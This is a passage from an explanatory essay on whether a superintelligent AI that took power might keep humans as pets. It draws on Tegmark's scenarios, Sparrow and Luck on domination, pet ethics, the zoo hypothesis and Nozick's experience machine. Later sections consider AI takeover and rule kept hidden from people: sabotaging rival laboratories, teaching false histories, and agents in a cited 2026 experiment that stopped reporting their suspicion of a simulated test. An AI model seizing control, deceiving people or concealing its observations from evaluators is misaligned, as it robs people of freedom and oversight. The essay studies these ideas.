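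| Livestock or working animal | The owner | Food, movement, breeding, numbers, and often when life ends | Usefulness, insurance |
| Protected wild population | The population, and anyone glad that it exists | Its boundaries, sometimes its numbers | A wish to preserve |
| Ward under a guardian | The ward | Whatever the ward can't safely decide | Concern for welfare |
| People left alone | The people | Only what might threaten the AI | Respect for boundaries, slight concern for what people want |

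If humans lived as pets, zoo animals or livestock do, they would be a fully kept population. A protected herd is more independent because it finds its own food and mates, though rangers may fence it in or cull it. A guardian may control much of a ward's life, but does so for the ward's sake, and a court can replace a bad guardian. People left alone on a small share of the AI's resources, perhaps the Earth and its sunlight, would run most of their own lives.

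*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In the zookeeper scenario, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. Tegmark suggests that the AI might keep them as a curiosity, much as people keep pandas, and points out that people design zoos to please visitors more than the pandas.

His other scenarios include much looser arrangements. In one, everybody knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, but most people approve, so they are more like wards than pets. In another, a "gatekeeper" AI interferes only as much as needed to stop anyone from building a second superintelligence. Almost any AI that spared people would have a reason to impose that restriction. The gatekeeper would have to control computer chips and research, and Conn notes that this arrangement would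 hold back technological progress forever, but it could let people choose their own meals, homes and families.

A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity and sees only one realistic alternative, in which humans survive as caretakers. The AI would keep a small group of people to repair its equipment if a disaster, such as a severe solar flare, disabled its robots. It would keep as few as possible, because every extra person uses resources and might rebel. It would also make them comfortable, since people who depend on the AI for everything have a strong reason to fix it. It might grant permission to have children by lottery or as a reward for good service. A. Nobody thinks this control over reproduction could be the arrangement's weak point, because people have often resisted governments that imposed it.

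These caretakers would have some of a pet's comforts, but they would be closer to guard dogs, because they would be fed for the work they might do. Humans would be useful in an emergency because they can improvise, and an AI that conditioned them never to question anything might destroy that ability. A. Nobody partly recognises this problem, and also concedes that a superintelligence could almost certainly design a better backup.

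People could survive without being pets. An AI that wanted information would need a sample of people, and one that wanted labour would need workers. An AI that cared slightly about what people want might leave them alone, because most people want to run their own lives. An AI would keep people as pets only if it enjoyed their company or wanted to look after them on its own terms, which are fairly specific motives.

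### From wolves to bulldogs

A pet's owner may also decide what kind of animal it will be. *Are we the Wolves now?*, a 2025 forum post, suggests that an AI might breed humans to be docile, calm, good at particular tasks or cheap to feed, as people bred dogs for hunting and guarding. With gene editing and artificial wombs, it wouldn't need many generations of ordinary breeding.

Even ordinary breeding can work quickly if the breeder is strict. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, letting only the tamest in each generation have pups. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups were eager for human contact, whimpering for attention and licking the experimenters. The founding foxes came from fur farms, so they were probably already tamer than wild ones. People also reproduce much more slowly than foxes, so an AI that relied on breeding alone would need far longer.

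An owner's affection wouldn't necessarily protect people from harm. Most bulldog breeders are very fond of bulldogs, yet they have bred them to have such flat faces and large heads that many struggle to breathe and vets deliver most litters by Caesarean section. An AI that loved its humans could do similar damage if it bred them for traits it liked, such as small size or gratitude.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think an AI fond of humans might edit them. Their other examples on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* include an AI that lets humanity change but steers the changes towards its own tastes, and one that separates people so that they can't kill each other. In *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, they consider an AI that feels something like a child's duty to its makers. They think this is unlikely, because few species care for their parents and humans evolved to do so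 under conditions that AI doesn't share. Even if an AI did feel such a duty, they argue, its version could be very strange, and it might keep people alive against their will, or give the last generation a modestly comfortable home while preventing it from having children.

An owner might also prefer a different pet. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a curious AI could create something more interesting than humans, and the same applies to company. A superintelligence could design a companion from scratch instead of choosing among existing animals, as people had to. This is a good argument against relying on an AI's general taste for companionship. It is weaker if the AI is attached to particular people, since someone who loves an old mongrel doesn't exchange it for a better-bred puppy. But an AI attached to the people alive at the takeover might not care whether they had descendants.

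The comparison with dogs also leaves out the animals that people didn't find appealing or useful. Some ancient wolves became dogs, but people across Europe and North America shot, trapped and poisoned many of those that stayed wild. By the 1920s they had killed off the packs in Yellowstone National Park. The US government brought wolves back to the park in 1995, and a wild population now lives there. Wolves and their relatives have therefore been companions, pests and protected wildlife, depending on what people wanted at the time.

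Even among the animals people keep, pets are a small minority. Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the world's livestock weigh about 630 million tonnes and its dogs about 20 million. Taking the family dog as the model for relations between a powerful species and a weaker one is therefore selective. But an AI wouldn't need meat or milk, so we can't use these figures to predict how it would treat humans.

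### Could a kind owner leave people free?

Suppose the AI is kind, doesn't alter anyone and gives people excellent lives. In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that this would still be a disaster, because people would no longer be free. He bases his argument on the work of Philip Pettit, the leading modern defender of republicanism, an old tradition of thought about citizenship.

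Pettit's first premise is that freedom requires the absence of *domination*, so you are not free if somebody could interfere with you whenever they liked, even if nobody does. He compares this to a horse whose rider lets it wander where it pleases but can pull the reins at any time.

He then defines domination by three conditions: one party dominates another to the extent that it can (1) interfere, (2) on an arbitrary basis, (3) in certain choices the other could make. Power is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. A democratic government that collects taxes interferes with its citizens but needn't dominate them, because they can challenge its decisions and remove it from office.

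Sparrow adds that a superintelligence would meet all three conditions. It could interfere in almost anything people did, and writers who worry about superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat human attempts to limit its power. Kindness would affect how it used its power but would not remove that power, so people would be dominated and unfree however well it treated them.

An AI could perhaps avoid this by consulting people and carrying out their wishes, like a civil service under an elected parliament. Sparrow grants that AI can be a useful tool in this way, but he says power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", meaning that those in power must justify their decisions and citizens can stop them if the reasons aren't good enough. Citizens' final check on a government is their ability to overthrow it, and they couldn't overthrow a superintelligence, even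 one that consulted them.

Sparrow also uses Pettit's *eyeball test*. Free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery, even if some are much richer, because none of them has arbitrary power over the rest. People couldn't meet a superintelligence as equals. Sparrow expects that they would try to please it, as dogs and cats please their owners for food, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might respond. He says that many women and employees will recognise this from living or working under someone with power over them. But the test depends on people having an accurate sense of their relationships, so it would fail if they didn't know that the AI had power over them.

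Domination is much broader than being kept. An AI that left people alone on Earth but could destroy them at any time would dominate them as much as one that held them in a zoo. Sparrow calls such people pets because of what the AI could do to them, whereas the table of keeping describes what it actually does.

### An AI that never wants to do harm

Sparrow argues that it isn't enough for developers to try to guarantee that an AI would never want to harm people, because the AI could still "eat" us if it did want to. He admits that the case pushes republican intuitions about liberty to their limits. He says people would remain free only if the AI were *unable* to act against humanity's interests, presumably because it was designed so that it could never want to.

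He doubts that this would work. He suggests that a machine that can't form certain desires may not be a genuine agent, and that people may not be able to impose such limits on a superintelligence anyway. Making its motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake it had made about people's interests.

The doubt about agency is the weakest of these. Morgan Luck, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University in Australia, points out in *Freedom, AI and God* (2024) that a decent person may be incapable of genuinely wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this stops the person from being an agent. Luck allows that being incapable of many more desires might be a greater problem.

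Sparrow's distinction between an AI that never wants to harm people and one that can't want to is also hard to defend. Both could harm people if they wanted to. If that ability is enough for domination, making the desire impossible doesn't help. If making it impossible does help, a reliable enough guarantee that the AI will never want to harm people ought to help nearly as much. Sparrow's practical point still holds, because nobody knows how to guarantee either.

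### Does unused power matter?

Many philosophers reject Pettit's first premise. In 1958 Isaiah Berlin gave the best-known account of *negative liberty*, in which people are free to the extent that nobody stops them from doing what they could otherwise do. An AI that could interfere but never did would leave people completely free in this sense. Sparrow thinks this view of freedom is popular partly because it suits the wealthy technology companies and investors who fund work on friendly AI and already have great power over their users. That may explain why some people hold the view, but it doesn't show that the view is false.

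Pets have little negative liberty, because their owners shut doors, hold leads and have them neutered, all of which is interference by any definition. Berlin and Pettit would disagree about whether people whom a powerful AI leaves alone are free, but they would agree that people living like dogs were unfree.

Unused power may also be dangerous, even if it isn't a loss of freedom. If a kind AI had a 0.1% chance each year of turning against people, it would have about an 8% chance of doing so during an 80-year human life and about a 63% chance over a thousand years. Someone who cares only about actual interference therefore has a good reason to want checks on the AI. If the AI can keep its values completely stable, this reason disappears and only Pettit's objection remains.

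That objection has awkward consequences for ordinary life, because people already live alongside powers they couldn't resist. In 2017 the philosopher Thomas Simpson argued that enough of your fellow citizens could always join forces and overpower you, so nobody could ever be fully free in Pettit's sense. Defenders of Pettit can answer that scattered citizens aren't an agent with a will of its own and would find it hard to combine. A single superintelligence wouldn't have that difficulty, so Sparrow's case is stronger than most that critics use against Pettit.

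A friendly AI might also reduce other kinds of domination, by protecting people from violent husbands and dictators. Luck notes that Pettit wondered in 1997 whether only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain the republic he described. People living under such an AI would trade many masters who interfere for one who could interfere far more but doesn't. Pettit accepts that domination comes in degrees, so it isn't obvious that this trade would leave them less free overall.

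### Would it be just as bad if God existed?

In the main reply to Sparrow, Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but denies that this would necessarily be bad. Luck argues that if we shouldn't want anything to dominate us, we shouldn't want God to exist. Even a perfectly good God could interfere without our permission, and nobody could overthrow God or meet God as an equal. So anyone who would be glad if God existed must reject one of Sparrow's premises.

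Luck rejects the premise that we should want to be as free as possible. In Luck's example, technology makes people so decadent and fearful that they decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. An AI that could never act against human interests would have to let them, while one that could override them would step in. Luck thinks the second AI is clearly better, and that we should instead want *optimal* freedom, which is as much as we can have while leaving room for a power that interferes only when interfering is right.

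Luck cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents unavoidably dominate their children, because removing that power entirely would destroy the intimacy and care that children need. Parents should dominate as little as they can, but it would be worse if they had no power to dominate at all.

The comparison with God is clever, but people have to decide whether to build a superintelligence, and they would have to do so without knowing that it would be good. Nobody has to make that decision about God, and Luck's God is good by definition. Parents aren't a close match either, since courts and social workers can take children away from them, and most children grow up and leave. No court would have that power over a superintelligence, and the humans in its care might never become independent.

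Luck doesn't claim that building a friendly superintelligence would be good, and isn't confident that one would be the right kind of agent to hold such power. Sparrow accepts that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become AI's pets. They disagree less about what to do now than their papers' titles suggest, but Luck shows that a loss of freedom can't settle the question by itself.

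### If only happiness counts

Some people think freedom matters only because it tends to make lives go better. Wozniak seemed quite content with the idea of being a well-kept family pet. As A. Nobody notes, a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness, might accept any loss of autonomy that made people happy enough.

*Are we the Wolves now?* asks whether it would be bad for an AI to breed calm, healthy people who suffered much less than we do. The post observes that dogs are generally happier than captive wolves. That is probably true, but dogs should be compared with wild wolves, because captivity frustrates a wolf's needs as a wild animal. Similarly, people under a kind AI should be compared with people who govern themselves, who have plenty of troubles but can do something about them.

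Utilitarians would also care about how many people there were. Ten thousand blissful humans kept by a superintelligence might have less total happiness than eight billion moderately happy ones would have had. So even someone who puts no value on freedom could object strongly to the caretaker scenario, or to a zoo.

The most attractive version of life under a kind AI is probably in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. Superintelligent machines called Minds run a society so rich that humans don't need to work and can do almost anything they like, including leave. But humans have no reliable way to hold a Mind to account. In *Excession* (1996), a ship's Mind reads people's thoughts without their consent. The other Minds shun it and give it an obscene nickname, but no human can make it stop.

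Banks's humans would fail Pettit's test, yet many readers would happily live in the Culture. That is some evidence that people would give up a lot of independence for a good enough life. It's weaker evidence about real AI, because readers can rely on Banks to keep most of the Minds kind, while someone deciding whether to build a real one couldn't be sure it would be.

### Is it wrong to keep a dog?

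If keeping animals as pets is wrong even when their owners are kind, it would be hard to defend keeping people that way. Gary Francione, an American legal scholar, argues that keeping pets is wrong because animals have a right not to be property, and because pets depend on their owners for everything, including when they eat and go outside. He has lived with rescued dogs and believes people have a duty to look after the pets that already exist. But he thinks people should stop breeding them, even though domesticated species would then die out.

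An AI that applied Francione's principle to captive humans would care for them well but not let them have children. Yudkowsky and Soares give almost exactly this outcome as an example of care gone wrong. Francione could reply that humans, unlike pugs, could be set free, and that an AI with his principles should free them.

Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka disagree with Francione in *Zoopolis* (2011). They deny that dependence is undignified in itself, since everyone depends on others as a child and many people do throughout their lives. They would make domesticated animals members of the community, with rights to care and protection and human helpers who try to work out what each animal wants. Wild animals, which can look after themselves, would have something like sovereignty over their own territory.

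By that standard, people spared in a takeover should have sovereignty too, because they governed themselves before the AI arrived. So even philosophers who defend living with dogs offer little support for an AI keeping humans as pets. Sparrow would add that a superintelligence could revoke any sovereignty it granted.

It would be cruel to turn a pug out into the forest, because it can't go back to living like a wolf. People alive at the time of a takeover could still feed and govern themselves, so a kind AI would have little excuse for keeping them. But after several generations of easy living or selective breeding, their descendants might no longer be able to do either, and setting them free without years of help could kill them.

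## Could a kept population fail to know it?

People kept by an AI could understand one part of their position and miss another, just as a family dog knows who feeds it but not that its ancestors hunted for themselves. They might not know that a machine rules them, that people ever lived differently, or that their surroundings are artificial. Each kind of ignorance can exist without the others, and an AI would have to do quite different things to produce each one.

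### A ruler that stays out of sight

In Tegmark's "protector god" scenario, as Conn summarises it, a nearly all-powerful AI maximises human happiness but intervenes only in ways that let people feel in control of their own destiny. It hides so well that many people doubt it exists. Others presumably believe in it, so the result might look more like a religious dispute than total ignorance.

An AI that kept people without their knowledge would have to act through events that have ordinary explanations. To stop a war, it might make a general miss a flight. It would also want to stop anyone from building a second superintelligence, and that would be harder to disguise. If 20 laboratories each had an independent 50% chance of succeeding, the chance of all 20 failing would be about one in a million. People would notice that something was wrong, but they might well blame a technical barrier instead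 of a saboteur. In *Living in the shadow of superintelligence*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant suggests that a superintelligence's goals would appear as conditions that almost always hold, perhaps even as the laws of physics. If so, an AI that interfered every time might be harder to detect than one that interfered occasionally.

The people in this scenario might not be a kept population. If they still decide what to eat, where to live and whether to have children, the AI guards them without keeping them. They would be kept only if it secretly arranged their options so that they always chose what it wanted.

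### Children of the reserve

Suppose instead that machines openly feed a few thousand people in a reserve. The grandchildren of the first inhabitants know that machines run everything, but they believe machines always have.

Over time, people would forget some of their past without the AI's help. The Sumerians built some of the world's first cities, yet for most of the past two thousand years nobody knew they had existed. Nineteenth-century scholars rediscovered them by deciphering clay tablets, and our own civilisation would leave far more behind. To hide that evidence, the AI would have to keep people away from ruins, mines and rubbish dumps. It would also have to stop parents from telling their children about the past, and even then the language would contain puzzling words such as "president" and "wages".

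It would be much easier to teach a false history in which people nearly destroyed themselves and the machines rescued them. The grandchildren would know that life had once been different but believe it had been worse, and the ruins would seem to confirm the story.

### A world made for its inhabitants

In the 1999 film *The Matrix*, machines keep people in tanks and feed their brains a simulated city to use their bodies as a power source. Bostrom (2003), in *The Simulation Argument*, calls that plot "ridiculous". A body gives off no more energy than its food contained, so the machines would do better to burn the food. Greenblatt gave a better reason for a simulation: running scanned minds as software would take very few resources.

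A perfect fake world would need an enormous amount of energy. In *The Planetarium Hypothesis*, Baxter (2001) calculated that a culture using the energy of a whole galaxy could perfectly simulate a world containing our present civilisation. If people spread across about 100 light years, no conceivable machine could keep up the illusion.

Bostrom's version requires only a virtual reality that seems completely realistic to the minds inside it, so a keeper would need to simulate the night sky in just enough detail to convince whoever is looking. On Karnofsky's assumptions, simulating the minds of all eight billion people would take roughly 53 times as many AI chips as the world had in January 2026, plus whatever their surroundings required. A population of ten thousand would need only about a thousand chips for their minds.

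*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) argues that our universe can't be a simulation because a complete theory of physics would include truths that no algorithm can reproduce. Even if that is correct, a keeper wouldn't need to reproduce all of physics to deceive the inhabitants.

Small mistakes can still give a fake away. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes an experiment that put AI agents in charge of a simulated crew's survival. The agents worked out that the world wasn't real because the equipment had never run, the clocks started at zero, and the crew had placeholder names. Crew members also briefly vanished from their compartments. After the researchers fixed these faults, the agents stopped mentioning a simulation in their written reports, though they may still have suspected one.

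Those agents had learned about the real world in training and could compare their surroundings with it. People born inside a simulation would have nothing to compare it with, so if objects occasionally vanished, they would probably assume that was how physics worked.

### Why would a ruler bother?

An AI could prevent resistance by hiding its control, but the weaker it is, the more it needs to hide and the less able it is to do so well. If people can still switch it off, it has a lot to lose if they notice it. An AI that can disable every weapon on Earth could rule openly.

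Other motives for hiding would remain as an AI grew more powerful. Biologists watch birds from behind screens because birds behave differently when they see people, and a curious AI might hide for the same reason. A kind AI might hide because knowing about it would make people unhappy. A curious or kind AI is therefore more likely to keep hiding than one that hides out of fear.

Secrecy fits badly with keeping pets. Much of the pleasure of owning a dog is that the dog knows you and runs to the door. An AI that wanted affection from its humans would have to let them meet it, though it could still lie about who it was. People who didn't know they had an owner would be more like animals in a nature reserve.

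### The people who were there

If an AI seized power within months, the people who lived through it would usually notice, because they would remember their governments being in charge the year before. An AI could keep a population from knowing only by taking over unseen, changing people's memories or waiting for the witnesses to die.

A hidden takeover is possible if machines already run most things and nobody asks who gives the orders. It would probably have to be bloodless, although survivors might blame an engineered pandemic on nature. The difficult part would be keeping the secret for as long as the AI ruled. With a 1% chance of exposure each year, it would have about a 37% chance of staying hidden for a century.

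Changing memories would be much harder. Nobody knows how to rewrite one person's memory of a whole year, let alone make billions of people's new memories agree with one another and with every diary and photograph. Software minds would be easier to edit, but the AI would have to scan everyone first.

Waiting for everyone who remembers the takeover to die would require no new technology, but it would be slow. A child who was ten at the takeover could describe it to her great-grandchildren eighty years later. Gradual disempowerment would also give people decades to forget how much influence they once had, but there might be no single ruler for them to discover.

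A quick takeover could therefore lead to a population that doesn't know it is kept, but probably not until a century later, when the survivors' descendants have replaced them. The survivors themselves would know unless the takeover was invisible or the AI altered their minds, and either would require much more than anything in Minsky's account.

### Aliens who don't want us to find them

Astronomers have argued for half a century about whether a powerful keeper could hide from the creatures it keeps. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why, if intelligent aliens are common, nobody has seen any. In *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), the radio astronomer John Ball suggested that aliens may be almost everywhere but have set our region aside as a wilderness area or zoo. He called the idea "psychologically unpleasant", according to IFLScience's *The Zoo Hypothesis*.

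In *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Ball (1985) listed ten possible answers to Fermi's question, including aliens that ignore us, study us discreetly, meddle in our affairs or use us as a laboratory experiment. Only discreet study without meddling counts as the zoo hypothesis. Ball borrowed a benevolent reason for such discretion from a 1977 article by Kuiper and Morris. If an advanced civilisation shared everything it knew, people would lose the joy of discovery and become permanent pupils.

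The main objection is that every alien would have to cooperate. Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, argues that the policy works only if a single civilisation is within reach of us, or if all of them obey a treaty. He tested whether the earliest civilisation could start a common culture that each newcomer then passed on to the next. For each pair he calculated

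H = (c × t)² − d²

where *t* is the time between the two civilisations becoming intelligent, *d* is the distance between them and *c* is the speed of light. If *H* is negative, the newcomer develops before any message can reach it. For example, a civilisation that arises 5,000 years after its predecessor but 10,000 light years away hears from it 5,000 years too late. Forgan simulated 30 sparsely populated galaxies, and the chain broke at least once in every one. A very long-lived early civilisation might still impose its rules on everyone, but he considers that improbable.

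The rules would also have to last. Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024) quotes Ian Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch, who point out that the rules may have had to hold for billions of years. *Oumuamua Is Not a Probe Sent to our Solar System* (2021) asks why aliens would have hidden for most of that time, when the only life here to hide from was microbes, dinosaurs, fish and trees.

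An AI that had taken over the Earth would avoid most of these problems. It would need to hide only from people, and only after it took control. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) notes that some objections to the zoo hypothesis are weaker if one civilisation controls our whole region, as a single AI ruler would. If thousands of AIs shared power, distance wouldn't matter, because they could exchange messages in a fraction of a second, but any one of them could tell people the truth.

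An AI would have to deceive the people who built it and make them forget that they once lived without it. Ball's aliens don't face this difficulty because they arrived before humans evolved.

Even a keeper that made no mistakes might leave traces. In *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, Crawford (2026) thinks the choice may be between the zoo hypothesis and a galaxy where technological life has always been very rare, and he leans towards the second. But he proposes testing the first by searching lunar soil for grains of unusual alloys. Any civilisation that works in space produces debris, starlight would push the smallest specks out between the stars, and a quarantine around the Earth might not stop them. Heat might similarly reveal an AI keeper, since its industry would have to release energy somewhere, though an AI that controlled the telescopes could hide this evidence.

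### Could it have happened already?

Nobody can completely rule out being kept, because a capable enough keeper could fake any evidence against it. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, show the limits of a partial search. They consider alien probes one to ten metres across that might be near us, and start from even odds that a region contains one. A search of 70% of the region would miss a probe 30% of the time, so finding nothing raises the chance that the region is empty to 1/(1 + 0.3), or 77%. Finding nothing in half the region raises it to 67%.

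If the probe can hide from any search, it escapes detection 100% of the time. The chance that the region is empty is then 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, the same as before the search, so people learn nothing however long they look. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu compare belief in such perfectly hidden aliens to a faith, and set it aside without claiming that it's false.

A hidden AI ruler that people had built by 2026 would need chips and electricity. Inspectors can count the chips and measure the electricity, so finding none missing would be evidence against such an AI. But if the AI also controlled the inspectors and their instruments, their results wouldn't be evidence either way. People couldn't trust their own experiments if something were secretly meddling in human affairs, so Ball puts that idea outside science. He adds that calling an idea unscientific is very different from calling it wrong.

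Evidence for a keeper has to be something we would be more likely to see if we were kept than if we were not. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) suggests that a simulated universe might show signs of a finite grid, rounding errors in its physical laws, or shortcuts that save computing. But a real universe might be grainy too, so graininess may not be evidence of a keeper. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found an AI model making this kind of mistake when it treated ordinary features of the real world as signs that real people were simulated.

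Bostrom's simulation argument seems to make the possibility worth taking seriously. He argues that at least one of three things must be true: almost all species like ours die out before reaching technological maturity, almost no mature civilisation wants to run simulations of minds like ours, or we are almost certainly in a simulation. He thought it might be reasonable to divide one's belief roughly evenly among them, which would put the chance that we are in one at about a third.

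Even if that figure is right, it isn't evidence for the humans-as-pets scenario. The simulators could be historians or artists who never took power, and simulated people who never lived outside aren't survivors of a takeover. Bostrom also says that people in a simulation should keep predicting the future by ordinary methods, such as past trends, science and common sense. He thinks we would probably never find out we were in one if the simulators didn't want us to. The clearest signs would be their telling us, or our being about to run such simulations ourselves.

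An untestable possibility gives a forecast very little support because it fits every forecast equally well. A hidden keeper is as compatible with AI progress stopping tomorrow as with a takeover next year. If we couldn't tell that AI was keeping us, that would explain the lack of evidence, but it gives us no reason to expect that AI will keep us.

### Is it better not to know?

A thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick bears on whether ignorance would make being kept better or worse. In 1974 he imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted, such as writing a great poem or being loved. In his 1989 version, you plug in for life and forget that you did. If only experiences matter, you should plug in, and a happy kept person loses nothing by not knowing that they are kept.

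Most people refuse to enter the experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84% of participants in a 2014 study by Dan Weijers refused, as did 71% of those who answered a shorter version in Hindriks and Douven's *Nozick's experience machine* (2018). Many philosophers concluded that people value contact with reality for its own sake. But about a third of those who refused in Weijers's study had ignored part of the set-up, for example by worrying that the machine would break down.

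The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question posed by Nozick's experience machine. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man knocks on your door, apologises that your whole life has been a computer program, and asks if you would like to be unplugged. Philosophy Break's *Does Nozick’s Experience Machine Refute Hedonism?* reports that most people who don't know what the real world would be like choose to stay. De Brigard (2025) argues in *Reality Doesn’t Matter* that attachment to the life they already have and a dislike of risk may explain much of what people say about Nozick's machine.

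The reversed scenario is closer to the position of a kept population, who would already be inside without having agreed to it. If most people would stay after learning the truth, a ruler would have less reason to hide it from them. But people might stay because leaving would mean losing everyone they knew, even if they cared a great deal about the truth. Their choice to stay also wouldn't show whether they would rather have been told. A woman who learns that her husband has lied to her for years may stay with him and still be furious about the lie.

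Ignorance could make people happier. The humans in Tegmark's zoo know they are kept and lament it, while those under his protector god mostly get on with their lives. But the AI would dominate both groups, and the group that didn't know could not bargain with it, store food in case it failed or notice when its behaviour began to change.

Doctors have sometimes hidden the truth from patients out of kindness. When Donald Oken surveyed doctors at a Chicago hospital in 1961, about 90% said they generally did not tell patients that they had cancer. By 1979, 97% of the doctors in a similar survey preferred to tell them. Treatments had improved, so patients had more decisions to make, but even incurable patients could use the truth to settle their affairs and say goodbye. A kept population with no hope of escape might have less use for the truth than those patients did, but if the ruler were hidden,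 only the ruler could judge whether that was so.
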